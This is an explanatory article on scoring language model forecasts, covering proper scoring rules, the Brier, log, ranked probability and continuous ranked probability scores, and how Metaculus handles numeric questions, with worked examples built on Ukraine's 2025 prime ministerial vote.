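# Scoring language model forecasts when the answer space is open ended

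## Forecast questions, scoring rules and answers without a fixed list

Forecast scoring assigns a number to a prediction based on what happened, so that people can compare forecasters. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method to check weather forecasts. Researchers now also use it to measure how well language models predict elections, sales figures and appointments. Scoring is simple when a question has two possible answers, but harder when the answer is a number, a date or a name and nobody can list every possible answer beforehand.

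### One event, four questions

On 17 July 2025 the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, appointed Yulia Svyrydenko prime minister by 262 votes. A week earlier, someone could have put that event to a forecaster in four ways:

- Yes/no: will parliament confirm Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister by 17 July 2025?
- Multiple choice: whom will parliament confirm by that date: Svyrydenko, somebody else, or nobody?
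- Number: how many members will vote for the new prime minister? (The chamber has 450 seats, as TimesLIVE's *Ukrainian parliament approves new prime minister Yulia Svyrydenko* (2025) noted.)
- Free text: "Who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025?"

The free-text wording comes almost word for word from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), who generated some 52,000 such questions from news articles to train language models. They avoided yes/no questions because a model with bad reasoning still gets about half of them right, so training on the result rewards a lot of bad reasoning. The yes/no version also gives the forecaster Svyrydenko's name, which the forecaster has to come up with in the free-text version.

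Tournaments still mostly avoid free text. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests for AI forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, 56% of the questions were yes/no, 31% asked for a number and 13% were multiple choice, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer round allowed only these kinds and "discrete" questions, whose answers are numbers that move in steps.

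Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event, so every outcome gets a probability and the probabilities add up to one. Resolution is the official determination of what happened. Chandak and colleagues attach resolution criteria to each question. For the Ukrainian question, the criteria specify a source (parliament's own announcement), a date and an answer format (the full name). Xinhua's *Ukrainian parliament appoints new PM* (2026) reported that parliament appointed Sergii Koretskyi on 16 July 2026, so without a date the right answer would depend on when somebody checks.

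Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 70% on a hundred separate questions, about seventy of them should come out yes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, pair calibration with sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who forecasts Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July by repeating the historical distribution for that date will be calibrated, but the forecast will not distinguish a hot year from a cool one.

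The idea also applies to numeric forecasts. A forecaster can state a 75th percentile, a value that the outcome should exceed no more than a quarter of the time. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) had 24 language models forecast quantities in FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game, 150 turns ahead. Outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time, so the models set these values far too low.

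### Why a scoring rule has to be proper

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. An obvious candidate is to score a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gave 80% to the correct answer gets 0.8.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows what goes wrong, using a fair die. Will the next roll be a six? The true probability is one sixth, about 17%. Across the six possible rolls, a forecaster who says 17% gets 0.83 five times and 0.17 once, which averages 0.72. A forecaster who says 5% gets 0.95 five times and 0.05 once, which averages 0.80. So a forecaster who knows the truth does better by stating something else. The log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, does not have this problem:

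| Stated probability of a six | Average naive score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 |

Higher is better in both columns. (The FAQ prints −0.51 in the last cell; the difference is rounding.)

A little algebra explains the table. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and states $r$. The expected naive score is

$$q\,r + (1-q)(1-r),$$

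which is a straight line in $r$. A straight line has its highest point at one end, so the best report is 0% whenever $q$ is below one half and 100% whenever it is above. On the die, saying 0% would average 0.83, better still than 5%. The expected log score is

$$q \ln r + (1-q)\ln(1-r),$$

which is a curve with a single peak. Its slope is $q/r - (1-q)/(1-r)$, and that equals zero only at $r = q$.

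A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse one. The distinction matters in practice because plain accuracy (how often the option with the highest probability came true) is proper but not strictly proper. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of a forecasting course by Zhang and Ding, describes a run of events that each have a 60% chance. One forecaster knows this, while another, Jean, thinks each event is certain. If both can only bet a point at even odds, they both bet yes every time and get the same score.

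A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts on average, not on every question. Whenever a die doesn't land on six, a forecaster who gave six a 5% chance scores better than one who gave it 17%, under the log score too (−0.05 against −0.19). It takes many questions for the honest forecaster to score reliably better.

### The Brier score and the log score for listed answers

The two dominant strictly proper scoring rules are the Brier score and the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a rule that forecasters could not game by being dishonest, and they trace the log score to a 1952 paper by Good. Among current tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

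For a yes/no question, let $p$ be the stated probability of yes, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Then

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{log} = \begin{cases}\ln p & \text{if } y=1\\ \ln(1-p) & \text{if } y=0.\end{cases}$$

The Brier score measures error, so lower is better. The log score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. Sign conventions vary, though. Waghmare and Ziegel put a minus sign in front of the logarithm, and Gneiting and Raftery put one in front of the Brier score, so a reader has to check whether higher or lower is better before comparing scores from two papers.

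The Brier score is strictly proper for much the same reason as the log score. With belief $q$ and report $r$, the expected Brier score is $(r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term is zero only when $r = q$, and the forecaster has no control over the second, which comes from the unpredictability of the event. On the die, reports of 5%, 17% and 30% have expected Brier scores of 0.153, 0.139 and 0.157. In the real world nobody knows $q$, so the two terms can't be calculated separately. Lee and colleagues get around this by using simulated worlds. They replay each world from the same starting point, typically a thousand times, count how often the event occurs, and report only $(r-q)^2$, which they call the excess Brier score.

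With several listed options, the forecast is a probability $p_j$ for each option $j$. If option $i$ is the one that happens, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_j (p_j - o_j)^2, \qquad \text{log} = \ln p_i,$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for the option that happened and 0 for every other.

Suppose a forecaster answering the multiple-choice question about Ukraine gave 30% to Svyrydenko, 60% to somebody else and 10% to nobody. Parliament confirmed Svyrydenko, so the log score is $\ln 0.3 = -1.20$ and the Brier score is $(0.3-1)^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.86$. Both are worse than the scores of a forecaster with no opinion who gave each option a third, which would be −1.10 and 0.67.

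A more hesitant forecaster gave Svyrydenko 25% and split the rest evenly. The log score is −1.39, worse than −1.20, because it depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, and 25% is less than 30%. The Brier score is 0.84, slightly better than 0.86, because this forecaster did not put 60% on a wrong option. Both rules are strictly proper, yet they disagree about who did better. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an unlimited number of questions.

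The Brier score also depends on the convention used. For two options, the sum over options is twice the yes/no Brier score, according to *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the documentation of the Python library scoringrules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the paper behind the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, divides the sum by the number of options, so the forecast with a Brier score of 0.86 would score 0.29 there.

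### What breaks when the list is open

Every formula so far assumes that the outcome was on the list and had a probability assigned to it. A language model that answers the free-text question with "Yulia Svyrydenko, 60%" leaves the other 40% unassigned. If parliament had chosen someone else, the log score would depend on that person's probability, which the model didn't give. Treating it as zero gives a score of minus infinity. The Brier score sums over every possible answer, so it also requires probabilities that the model didn't give.

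A common fix is to set a minimum probability. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, never lets the probability in its log loss fall below 0.001, which caps the loss at about 6.9 points. This is reasonable when the list of answers is short. On an open question, assigning at least 0.001 to every answer someone might type makes the total far greater than one, so the values no longer form a probability distribution.

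An "other" option is of limited help, because a forecaster can put 90% on it without any idea who the answer will be. For some questions, it isn't possible to write a useful list at all. Chandak and colleagues give the example of which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in.

The answer format can also leave some probabilities missing. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark paper, has multiple-choice questions with a complete list of options, but it records only the option the model picked and the model's confidence $c$ in that option. The score is $(1-c)^2$ if the pick was right and $c^2$ if it was wrong. It does not depend on how the model would have divided the remaining probability among the other options, and the paper describes it as a reduced version of the several-option rule.

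The same answer can also be spelled in several ways. The Rada's English notice has "Yulia Svyrydenko", while Romanenko (2025), *Ukrainian parliament appoints Svyrydenko as PM*, in Ukrainska Pravda, has "Yuliia Svyrydenko". Komersant Ukrainian's *Rada appoints Sviridenko Prime Minister of Ukraine* (2025) uses a third spelling in its headline but "Svyrydenko" in the article. All of these are transliterations of one woman's Cyrillic name. A program that compares strings letter by letter would mark two of the three answers wrong. If the recorded answer were "Yulia Svyrydenko", the program would also give a forecast with 40% on "Yulia" and 20% on "Yuliia" a log score of $\ln 0.4 = -0.92$, although the forecaster put 60% on the right person and should have received $\ln 0.6 = -0.51$. Names like these are an easy case, since most readers can see at a glance that they match.

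Numerical answers raise a different problem because a wrong answer can still be a good one. Parliament's count was 262. If the 451 possible counts, from 0 to 450, are treated as a list of options, a forecaster who was certain of 261 and one who was certain of 40 both get a Brier score of 2, the worst possible, and a log score of minus infinity. Neither score accounts for how close one option is to another. Dates have the same problem. *WorldReasoner* counts an answer about when something will happen as accurate only if it matches the true timeframe exactly, and it doesn't use Brier or log scores for dates or quantities.

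Scoring forecasts by the size of their error puts each score in the unit of the question. One question in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament was "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver globally in Q1 2026?", and for a 2025 round Metaculus gave "$4.6M" and "200 measles cases" as typical answers. A forecast that is off by 5,000 is very good for a company that delivers hundreds of thousands of vehicles a quarter, but very bad when the answer is 200 measles cases. Averaging the raw errors therefore lets the questions with the largest numbers determine the ranking.

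The June version of Lee and colleagues' benchmark, *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), divides each score by a fixed range for its kind of question: 40 for a count of cities, 60 for technologies, and 2,000 for the size of a treasury. A miss of 20 becomes a penalty of 0.5 on cities and 0.01 on the treasury. This makes it possible to average scores across kinds of question, but the weights depend on the ranges chosen. A range of 1,000 for the treasury would have doubled its weight.

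Four approaches address these problems. Metaculus keeps the log score. For numeric questions, it applies the score to the probability density (probability per unit of the scale) that the forecast placed at the true value. Lee and colleagues approximate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which gives credit for near misses, and divide it by a fixed scale. Chandak and colleagues ask for one free-text answer and the probability that it is right, then have another language model judge whether the answer means the same as the correct one. *Forecast-Dojo* gives the model a fixed list of outcomes and accepts only an exact match with one of the labels.

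## Scoring the probability placed on the outcome: the log score

The log score needs a small change for numbers and dates, because on a continuous scale every exact value has probability zero. It uses the probability density $f$ at the value $y$ that occurred:

$$\text{log score} = \ln f(y).$$

In the Ukrainian vote, 262 members backed Svyrydenko. If a forecaster had spread 60% of the probability evenly over the 40 votes from 250 to 290, the density would be 0.6/40 = 0.015 per vote, and the log score would be $\ln 0.015 = -4.20$. In units of 200 votes, the same range is 0.2 units wide, so the density is 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the log score is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. A density can exceed 1 because it is probability per unit, and only the total area under the curve has to equal 1. The log score for a number can therefore be positive, which it never is for a listed answer.

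Changing the unit added $\ln 200 = 5.30$ to the score, and it would add the same amount to every other forecaster's score. A single log score on a numeric question therefore means little, but the difference between two forecasters' scores is the same in any unit.

### Ignoring everything except the outcome

The log score is local, meaning that it ignores how a forecast spread probability over outcomes that didn't happen. Supporters think this is right. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only on "the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value".

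*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) shows what can happen when a score depends on more than the probability placed on the outcome. Two forecasts have the same shape, with two separate peaks and nothing in between. Forecast A has its gap at 0. Forecast B has its gap at 1, and one of its peaks covers 0. If the outcome is 0, B gave it a high density and A gave it none. Yet A gets the better score under CRPS, the main alternative to the log score for numeric questions, because 0 is A's median. A forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome is its median, so A scores best on an outcome it ruled out.

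Anyone who wants a local rule has very little choice. With three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper one, apart from changes of unit and starting point. The argument is short if the score changes smoothly with the probability. Let $s(p)$ be the score for having given probability $p$ to what happened. A forecaster who believes $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and states $p_1, \dots, p_n$ expects to score

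$$\sum_i q_i\, s(p_i).$$

The stated probabilities must add up to one, so the forecaster can raise one only by lowering another. At the best report, moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, which means that $q_i\, s'(p_i) = q_j\, s'(p_j)$ for every pair. If the rule is proper, the honest report is a best report, so

$$q_i\, s'(q_i) = q_j\, s'(q_j).$$

With three outcomes, $q_i$ and $q_j$ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than one, since the third outcome takes the remaining probability. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.8 can't appear in the same forecast, but each can appear next to 0.1, so $q\,s'(q)$ has the same value at 0.7 and at 0.8 as it does at 0.1. The same argument works for any two probabilities, so $q\,s'(q)$ is a constant $c$. Integrating $s'(q) = c/q$ gives $s(q) = c \ln q$ plus a constant.

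With two outcomes the argument fails, because $q_j$ must equal $1 - q_i$, and the Brier score then passes the test. Written so that higher is better, it is $-(1-q)^2$ with slope $2(1-q)$, so both sides of the equation equal $2q(1-q)$. Locality therefore separates the two rules only when there are more than two outcomes.

Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, credit Bernardo with the same result for densities. They also describe a way around it. A rule can look at the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome as well as its height, and still ignore the rest of the curve. The Hyvärinen score does this:

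$$2\,\frac{f''(y)}{f(y)} - \left(\frac{f'(y)}{f(y)}\right)^2.$$

The Hyvärinen score is proper for smooth densities, and lower is better. It would be useless for a forecast entered as a step function, as on Metaculus, because the slope and curvature are zero on every step, whatever its height.

The uniqueness result is a reason to choose the log score only for someone who already wants locality. Du concedes that locality alone doesn't settle which kind of rule is better, and argues for the log score because it gives the same comparison on any scale and its values have a plain meaning.

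### Dollars, log dollars and bits

Suppose a question about a company's revenue resolves at \$4.6 million. One forecaster spread their probability evenly from \$4 million to \$5 million, a density of 1 per million dollars. Another spread it evenly from \$2 million to \$10 million, a density of 0.125 per million dollars. The first density is eight times the second, so the first forecaster's log score is higher by $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$.

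A forecaster might be scored on the logarithm of revenue instead, since a miss of \$1 million matters more to a small company than to a large one. If $z = \ln x$, a small interval of width $dx$ around $x$ becomes an interval of width $dx/x$ around $z$ and contains the same probability, so the density of $z$ is $x\,f(x)$. At the outcome the two densities become 4.6 and 0.575, and the first is still eight times the second. Any smooth one-to-one change of scale multiplies both forecasters' densities at the outcome by the same factor, so the difference between their log scores doesn't change.

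CRPS doesn't have this property. Du compares two forecasts of wind speed and then converts them into forecasts of wind power, which grows with the cube of the speed. The ranking of the two forecasts reverses at an outcome of 11.5 when they are scored on speed, but at the equivalent of 11.9 when they are scored on power. For outcomes in between, which forecast scores better depends on whether the question was about speed or power, although the forecasters knew the same things in both cases.

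Dividing the lead of 2.08 by $\ln 2$ converts it to 3 bits. Each bit is a doubling of the probability placed on what happened, so the leading forecaster gave it eight times as much probability as the other did. If the lead averages one bit over many questions, the better forecaster typically gave the outcome twice as much probability as the other.

The log score is also a rate of return in Kelly betting, where a gambler splits all their money across the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds using probabilities $r_i$, so a winning bet on outcome $i$ returns $1/r_i$ times the stake. If the gambler stakes a share $p_i$ of their money on each outcome, their money is multiplied by $p_i/r_i$ when outcome $i$ happens. The logarithm of that factor is the difference between the gambler's and the bookmaker's log scores.

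In the multiple-choice version of the Ukrainian question, one forecaster gave Svyrydenko 30% and the other gave her 25%, but the second had the better Brier score. If the second forecaster had been the bookmaker and the first had bet against them, the first forecaster's money would have grown by a factor of 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 at the second's expense. Over many questions, these factors multiply and the log scores add.

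### How Metaculus computes it

The formula doesn't settle practical matters such as what to do about a density of zero. Metaculus handles numeric and date questions as follows.

1. **It rescales the range.** Each question has a range of answers, which the platform maps onto a scale from 0 to 1. Metaculus can do this linearly or logarithmically, and it turns dates into timestamps first.
2. **It takes the forecast as 201 cumulative values.** Each value is the probability that the answer lies below a given point, and the points divide the range into 200 equal steps. The density in a step is 200 times the amount by which the cumulative probability rises across it.
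3. **It sets a floor.** The density may not fall below 0.01, which is one hundredth of a flat forecast. In the submission rules, as Metaculus documents them, each cumulative value must exceed the one before by at least 0.01/200 = 0.00005.
4. **It sets a cap.** The scores FAQ puts the highest density at about 35. The submission rules let the cumulative probability rise by at most 0.2 in one step, which works out at 40.
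5. **It treats answers beyond the range separately.** A bound can be closed, meaning that the answer can't lie past it, or open. The forecaster doesn't draw a curve beyond an open bound but does state how much probability lies there, and this has to be at least 0.1%. If the answer falls there, Metaculus scores that probability as if the question had been "Will the value be above the upper bound?"

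The log score is consistent when a forecast uses densities inside the range and probabilities outside it. For example, a forecast with 90% inside the range and a density of 3 at the outcome can be split into two forecasts, a 90% probability that the answer falls in the range and a density of 3/0.9 at the outcome given that it does. Their log scores add up to $\ln 0.9 + \ln(3/0.9) = \ln 3$, the same score as the single curve.

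For discrete questions, the score uses the probability of the outcome instead of the density. Metaculus sets the floor at 0.01 divided by the number of possible answers in the range, so with ten answers each gets at least 0.1%. The cap is also inversely proportional to the number of answers, and it has no effect when there are 40 or fewer. Each answer has its own step, so forecasters don't need the spikes on whole numbers that jkraybill, in *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, worked out for a question with three possible answers in the continuous format.

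### The baseline score

Few people can tell whether a log score of 1.10 is good. The baseline score compares it with a flat forecast. The general formula that Metaculus gives is 100 times the difference between the two log scores, divided by a scaling constant. For continuous questions the constant is 2, so with $b$ as the density of the flat forecast,

$$\text{baseline score} = 100 \times \frac{\ln f(y) - \ln b}{2} = 50 \ln \frac{f(y)}{b}.$$

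When both bounds are closed, $b = 1$. The flat forecast leaves 5% of its probability beyond each open bound, so $b$ is 0.95 with one open bound and 0.9 with two.

Metaculus gives −230 as the worst possible score on a continuous question and +183 as the best. The log score formula reproduces both limits, but the worst score requires closed bounds and the best requires open ones. With the density at its floor of 0.01 and both bounds closed, the formula gives $50 \ln 0.01 = -230.3$. With a density of 35 and both bounds open, it gives $50 \ln(35/0.9) = 183.0$, whereas closed bounds would give only +178.

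Suppose, for example, that Metaculus had asked how many members would vote for the new prime minister, with a range from 200 to 400 and both bounds open. Each of the 200 steps is then one vote wide. All the forecasts below put 5% probability below the range and 5% above it. The answer is 262.

| Forecast inside the range | Density at 262 | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% spread evenly | 0.9 | 0 |
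| 60% on 250–290, 30% on the rest | 3 | +60 |
| 80% on 260–270, 10% on the rest | 16 | +144 |
| 80% on 300–340, 10% on the rest | 0.125 | −99 |
| Floor at 262, 90% in total | 0.01 | −225 |

The third forecaster took a risk, because the log score gives no credit for a near miss. If they had placed the same ten-vote block at 264–274, two votes too high to cover the answer, they would have scored −107, worse than the fourth forecaster, whose block starts 38 votes away.

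Suppose 410 members had voted in favor. All five forecasters above put 5% beyond the upper bound, the same as the flat forecast, so they would all get 0. With the same multiplier of 50, somebody who had put 10% there would get $50 \ln 2 = +35$, and somebody who had put the minimum of 0.1% there would get −196.

Comparing a forecast with a flat one makes its score depend partly on the scale. Suppose the revenue question had a closed range from \$1 million to \$100 million. On a linear scale, the flat forecast has a density of about 0.010 per million at \$4.6 million. On a logarithmic scale, the flat forecast puts more probability at the low end, so its density at \$4.6 million is about 0.047 per million. The same forecast would score 77 points less on the logarithmic scale because it is compared with this higher density. The gap between any two forecasters' scores stays the same as long as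 neither hits the floor or the cap, which also change with the scale.

Metaculus chose the multiplier of 50 from past data, only so that numeric and yes/no questions would have about the same average score. One bit is worth 100 points on a yes/no question and about 35 on a numeric one. This matters when adding scores from different kinds of question.

### Unbounded losses

Critics of the log score usually object that no number of good forecasts can make up for a single forecast of zero on something that happens. Supporters reply that the forecaster said the event was impossible and it happened. A Kelly gambler who staked nothing on the outcome would have no money left to bet with.

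That is a fair reply to someone who typed in a zero on purpose, but it is less convincing when the zero comes from a program that fitted a narrow curve to a few percentiles. Platforms limit the loss, but the limit on Metaculus still allows large losses. The median baseline score on continuous questions was +14 as of November 2023, so one forecast with the lowest possible score cancels about sixteen median scores.

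Even well away from the floor, the log score penalizes a forecast more for being too narrow than for being too wide. Du considers outcomes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and two forecasts centered in the right place, one too wide and one too narrow by the same factor. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the wide forecast has an expected log score 0.49 higher, or about 24 baseline points. CRPS ranks the narrow one higher. This example covers one family of curves and is not a general law, but it is relevant to language models, whose ranges are often too narrow, as in the FreeCiv forecasts that Lee and colleagues collected.

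The log score also has no upper limit when the forecast is a density, because a density can be arbitrarily high. Without a cap, a forecaster who knew the exact answer could get as high a score as they liked by putting a narrow enough spike on it.

### Whether a floor or a cap disturbs properness

Whether the log score stays strictly proper under a floor and a cap depends on how the platform imposes them. Waghmare and Ziegel define properness relative to a set of permitted forecasts. If everyone has to submit a curve that respects the floor and the cap, the log score is still strictly proper for forecasters whose real beliefs also respect them. This guarantee doesn't cover forecasters whose beliefs fall outside the permitted set.

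The floor can lower a forecaster's score only slightly. On a question with closed bounds, a forecaster can mix their honest curve with 1% of the flat forecast. The mixture never drops below 0.01 and is everywhere at least 99% as high as the honest curve, so it scores at most $-50 \ln 0.99 = 0.5$ baseline points less, whatever the outcome. If the platform does the mixing, the forecaster has a reason to submit a slightly sharper curve than they believe, to cancel the mixing out, but they can't gain more than that half point.

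The cap does more harm, because it can leave a forecaster without a single best report. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the answer lies in one particular step. They can put only 20% there, which gives a density of 40 and, with closed bounds, a score of +184. They have to place the other 80% elsewhere, and because the score is local, every way of doing so has the same expected score. A reader of the curve can't tell which parts reflect the forecaster's beliefs.

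A floor does more harm when the formula raises small probabilities without lowering the others to compensate, as the *Forecast-Dojo* benchmark does with its floor of 0.001. Suppose a forecaster believes that one option has a 99.5% chance and that ten others have 0.05% each. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.0395. A report of 100% on the favorite and zero on the rest has an expected loss of 0.0345, because the formula treats each zero as 0.001, which makes the eleven probabilities add up to 1.01. The gain is small on one question with a short list, but it grows with the number of unlikely options, and it rewards the forecaster for reporting probabilities it doesn't believe.

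### Why Metaculus uses it

Metaculus redesigned its scores in November 2023, and its goals included making them simple and mathematically proper. The Brier score would have met both, but Metaculus kept the log score because it is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% and above 90%, and because forecasting rare events with large consequences is one of the platform's main goals.

The log score is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. The expected Brier penalty is $0.009^2 = 0.000081$, the same as for saying 50.9% about a coin flip. Under the log score, the expected penalty is about 87 times as large for the rare event as for the coin flip (0.0141 against 0.00016). Somebody preparing for a pandemic would probably prefer the log score, because a tenfold error in the probability of a disaster can change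 what they do, while a 0.9-percentage-point error about a coin flip can't.

The choice of a local score for numeric questions was a closer decision. Metaculus weighed it against global scores, which use the whole distribution and reward forecasts for being close to the answer. Global scores are somewhat more complicated, and many users Metaculus surveyed found them unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks, the shape in Du's example. Many also found it counterintuitive that a local score doesn't reward closeness. Metaculus had hoped for a strong preference, but the results were fairly evenly split, and it kept the kind of score it already had. The leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* has since ranked language models by a score built on the log score.

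## Giving credit for near misses: ranked probability scores and CRPS

Metaculus users disagreed about whether a forecast should earn credit for being close. In the Ukrainian vote example, the forecast that missed the answer by two votes got a slightly lower log score than the one that missed it by 38. Someone who had planned around the first forecast would have been off by 2 to 12 votes, compared with 38 to 78 for the second.

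*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) compares two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match. Both give 35% to two goals, the actual result, so they get the same log score, even though one puts the rest of its probability on nearby numbers and the other puts much of it far away. Bosse and colleagues consider the second forecast less useful, and think scores should probably take closeness into account in most settings that involve decisions.

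### Ordered categories

The ranked probability score (RPS) applies the Brier score to cumulative probabilities. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) traces it to a 1969 paper by Epstein. Suppose a question has $K$ categories in a natural order. Let $P_k$ be the probability that the forecast gives to category $k$ or lower, and let $O_k$ be 1 if the outcome is in category $k$ or lower and 0 if it isn't. Then

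$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (P_k - O_k)^2,$$

and lower is better. The sum leaves out the last category because $P_K$ and $O_K$ are both always 1.

Take five bins, with the outcome in bin 3. A clustered forecast gives the bins 0.05, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.05. A scattered one gives them 0.33, 0.02, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.33. Both put 30% on bin 3, so both have a log score of −1.20. RPS turns the five bins into four yes/no questions:

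| Question | Answer | Clustered: probability of yes | Penalty | Scattered: probability of yes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 1? | no | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.33 | 0.1089 |
| Bin 2 or lower? | no | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| Bin 3 or lower? | yes | 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.65 | 0.1225 |
| Bin 4 or lower? | yes | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.67 | 0.1089 |
| RPS | | | 0.25 | | 0.46 |

The ordinary Brier score barely separates the two (0.675 against 0.709), and the gap doesn't depend on the positions of the bins, because shuffling the probabilities among the four wrong bins would leave it unchanged.

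RPS and the Brier score sometimes rank forecasts differently. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example about wind farm output, also with five bins and the outcome in bin 3, that compares the forecasts (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0). The first has the better Brier score, 0.20 against 0.24, because its misplaced probability is spread over more bins. The second has the better RPS, 0.08 against 0.10, because all of its misplaced probability is in the bins next to the outcome.

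Some papers, including *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026), divide the sum by $K-1$, which would make the scores in the table 0.06 and 0.12. With two categories there is only one question, so RPS is the yes/no Brier score.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses RPS to score language models on ordered confidence labels (very high, high, medium and low). The paper rejects the log and Brier scores because they count every wrong label as equally wrong, so "low" would be no worse than "high" when the right label is "very high".

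RPS makes sense only if the order of the categories does. For football results the usual order is home win, draw, away win, so a draw counts as a near miss for a win by either side. People dispute whether this closeness should count, even in sport, where RPS is a standard measure. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) is subtitled "The case against the Ranked Probability Score".

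### From bins to numbers

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to a continuous scale. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecast gives to an answer of $x$ or less, and let $y$ be the true answer. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if $y$ is at or below $x$ and 0 otherwise. Every $x$ is a threshold with its own yes/no question: will the answer be $x$ or less? The forecast's probability of yes is $F(x)$, so the squared difference is the Brier score on that question. The integral adds up these Brier scores over every threshold.

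Here are four forecasts of the Ukrainian vote under both scores. Each assigns 5% probability to fewer than 200 votes and 5% to more than 400, and the CRPS column adds up the scores at the thresholds from 200 to 400.

| Forecast inside the range | Baseline score (higher is better) | CRPS in votes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% spread evenly | 0 | 25.0 |
| 80% on 260–270, 10% on the rest | +144 | 3.1 |
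| 80% on 264–274, 10% on the rest | −107 | 6.1 |
| 80% on 300–340, 10% on the rest | −99 | 43.0 |

Under CRPS, the forecast that missed by two votes ranks a close second, well ahead of the flat one, and the forecast that missed by 38 ranks last.

If a forecaster names a single number, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at that number. The squared difference is 1 between the forecast and the answer and 0 everywhere else, so CRPS equals the absolute error. If the answer is 262 votes, a forecaster who was certain of 261 gets a CRPS of 1, and one who was certain of 40 gets 222. The Brier score gives both the worst possible mark. CRPS is in the units of the question, though, so averaging it over unlike questions causes trouble.

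CRPS has a second form that needs no integral. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the forecast. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the answer, and the second is half the average distance between two draws. To see that the two forms agree, note that the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them. A threshold $x$ separates $X$ from $y$ with probability $1-F(x)$ if $y \le x$, and with probability $F(x)$ otherwise. It separates $X$ from $X'$ with probability $2F(x)(1-F(x))$. For $y \le x$, the threshold therefore contributes

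$$(1-F) - F(1-F) = (1-F)^2,$$

and for $y > x$ it contributes $F - F(1-F) = F^2$. Those are the two values that the squared difference takes in the integral.

Subtracting the second term makes the score proper. With the first term alone, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median of their beliefs, however uncertain they were.

Many tests of language models still use single-number forecasts. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with specialized time-series models on 190 quantities, including search trends, commodity prices and exchange rates. The paper scored forecasts by absolute error divided by a scale, which can't distinguish a model that had good reason to be confident from one that was guessing.

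Comparing single numbers with full distributions is even worse. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) took nine quantiles from each time-series model but only the median from each language model, because requests for many quantiles caused formatting errors that persisted across retries. It scored both with the quantile loss, which at level $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ per unit when the answer is above the forecast and $1-\alpha$ per unit when it is below. Averaged over all levels, this loss is half the CRPS. *WhatIf-Bench* acknowledges that scoring only the median puts the language models at a disadvantage. For example, if a quantity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect forecaster has an expected loss of 0.40 at the median and 0.31 on average over the nine levels. A language model with perfect medians would therefore have a loss 29% higher than a time-series model with perfect quantiles.

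### Scoring a handful of sampled answers

The second form of CRPS suits language models, since anybody can ask a model the same question several times and treat the answers as draws. With $N$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the estimate is

$$\frac1N \sum_i |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|.$$

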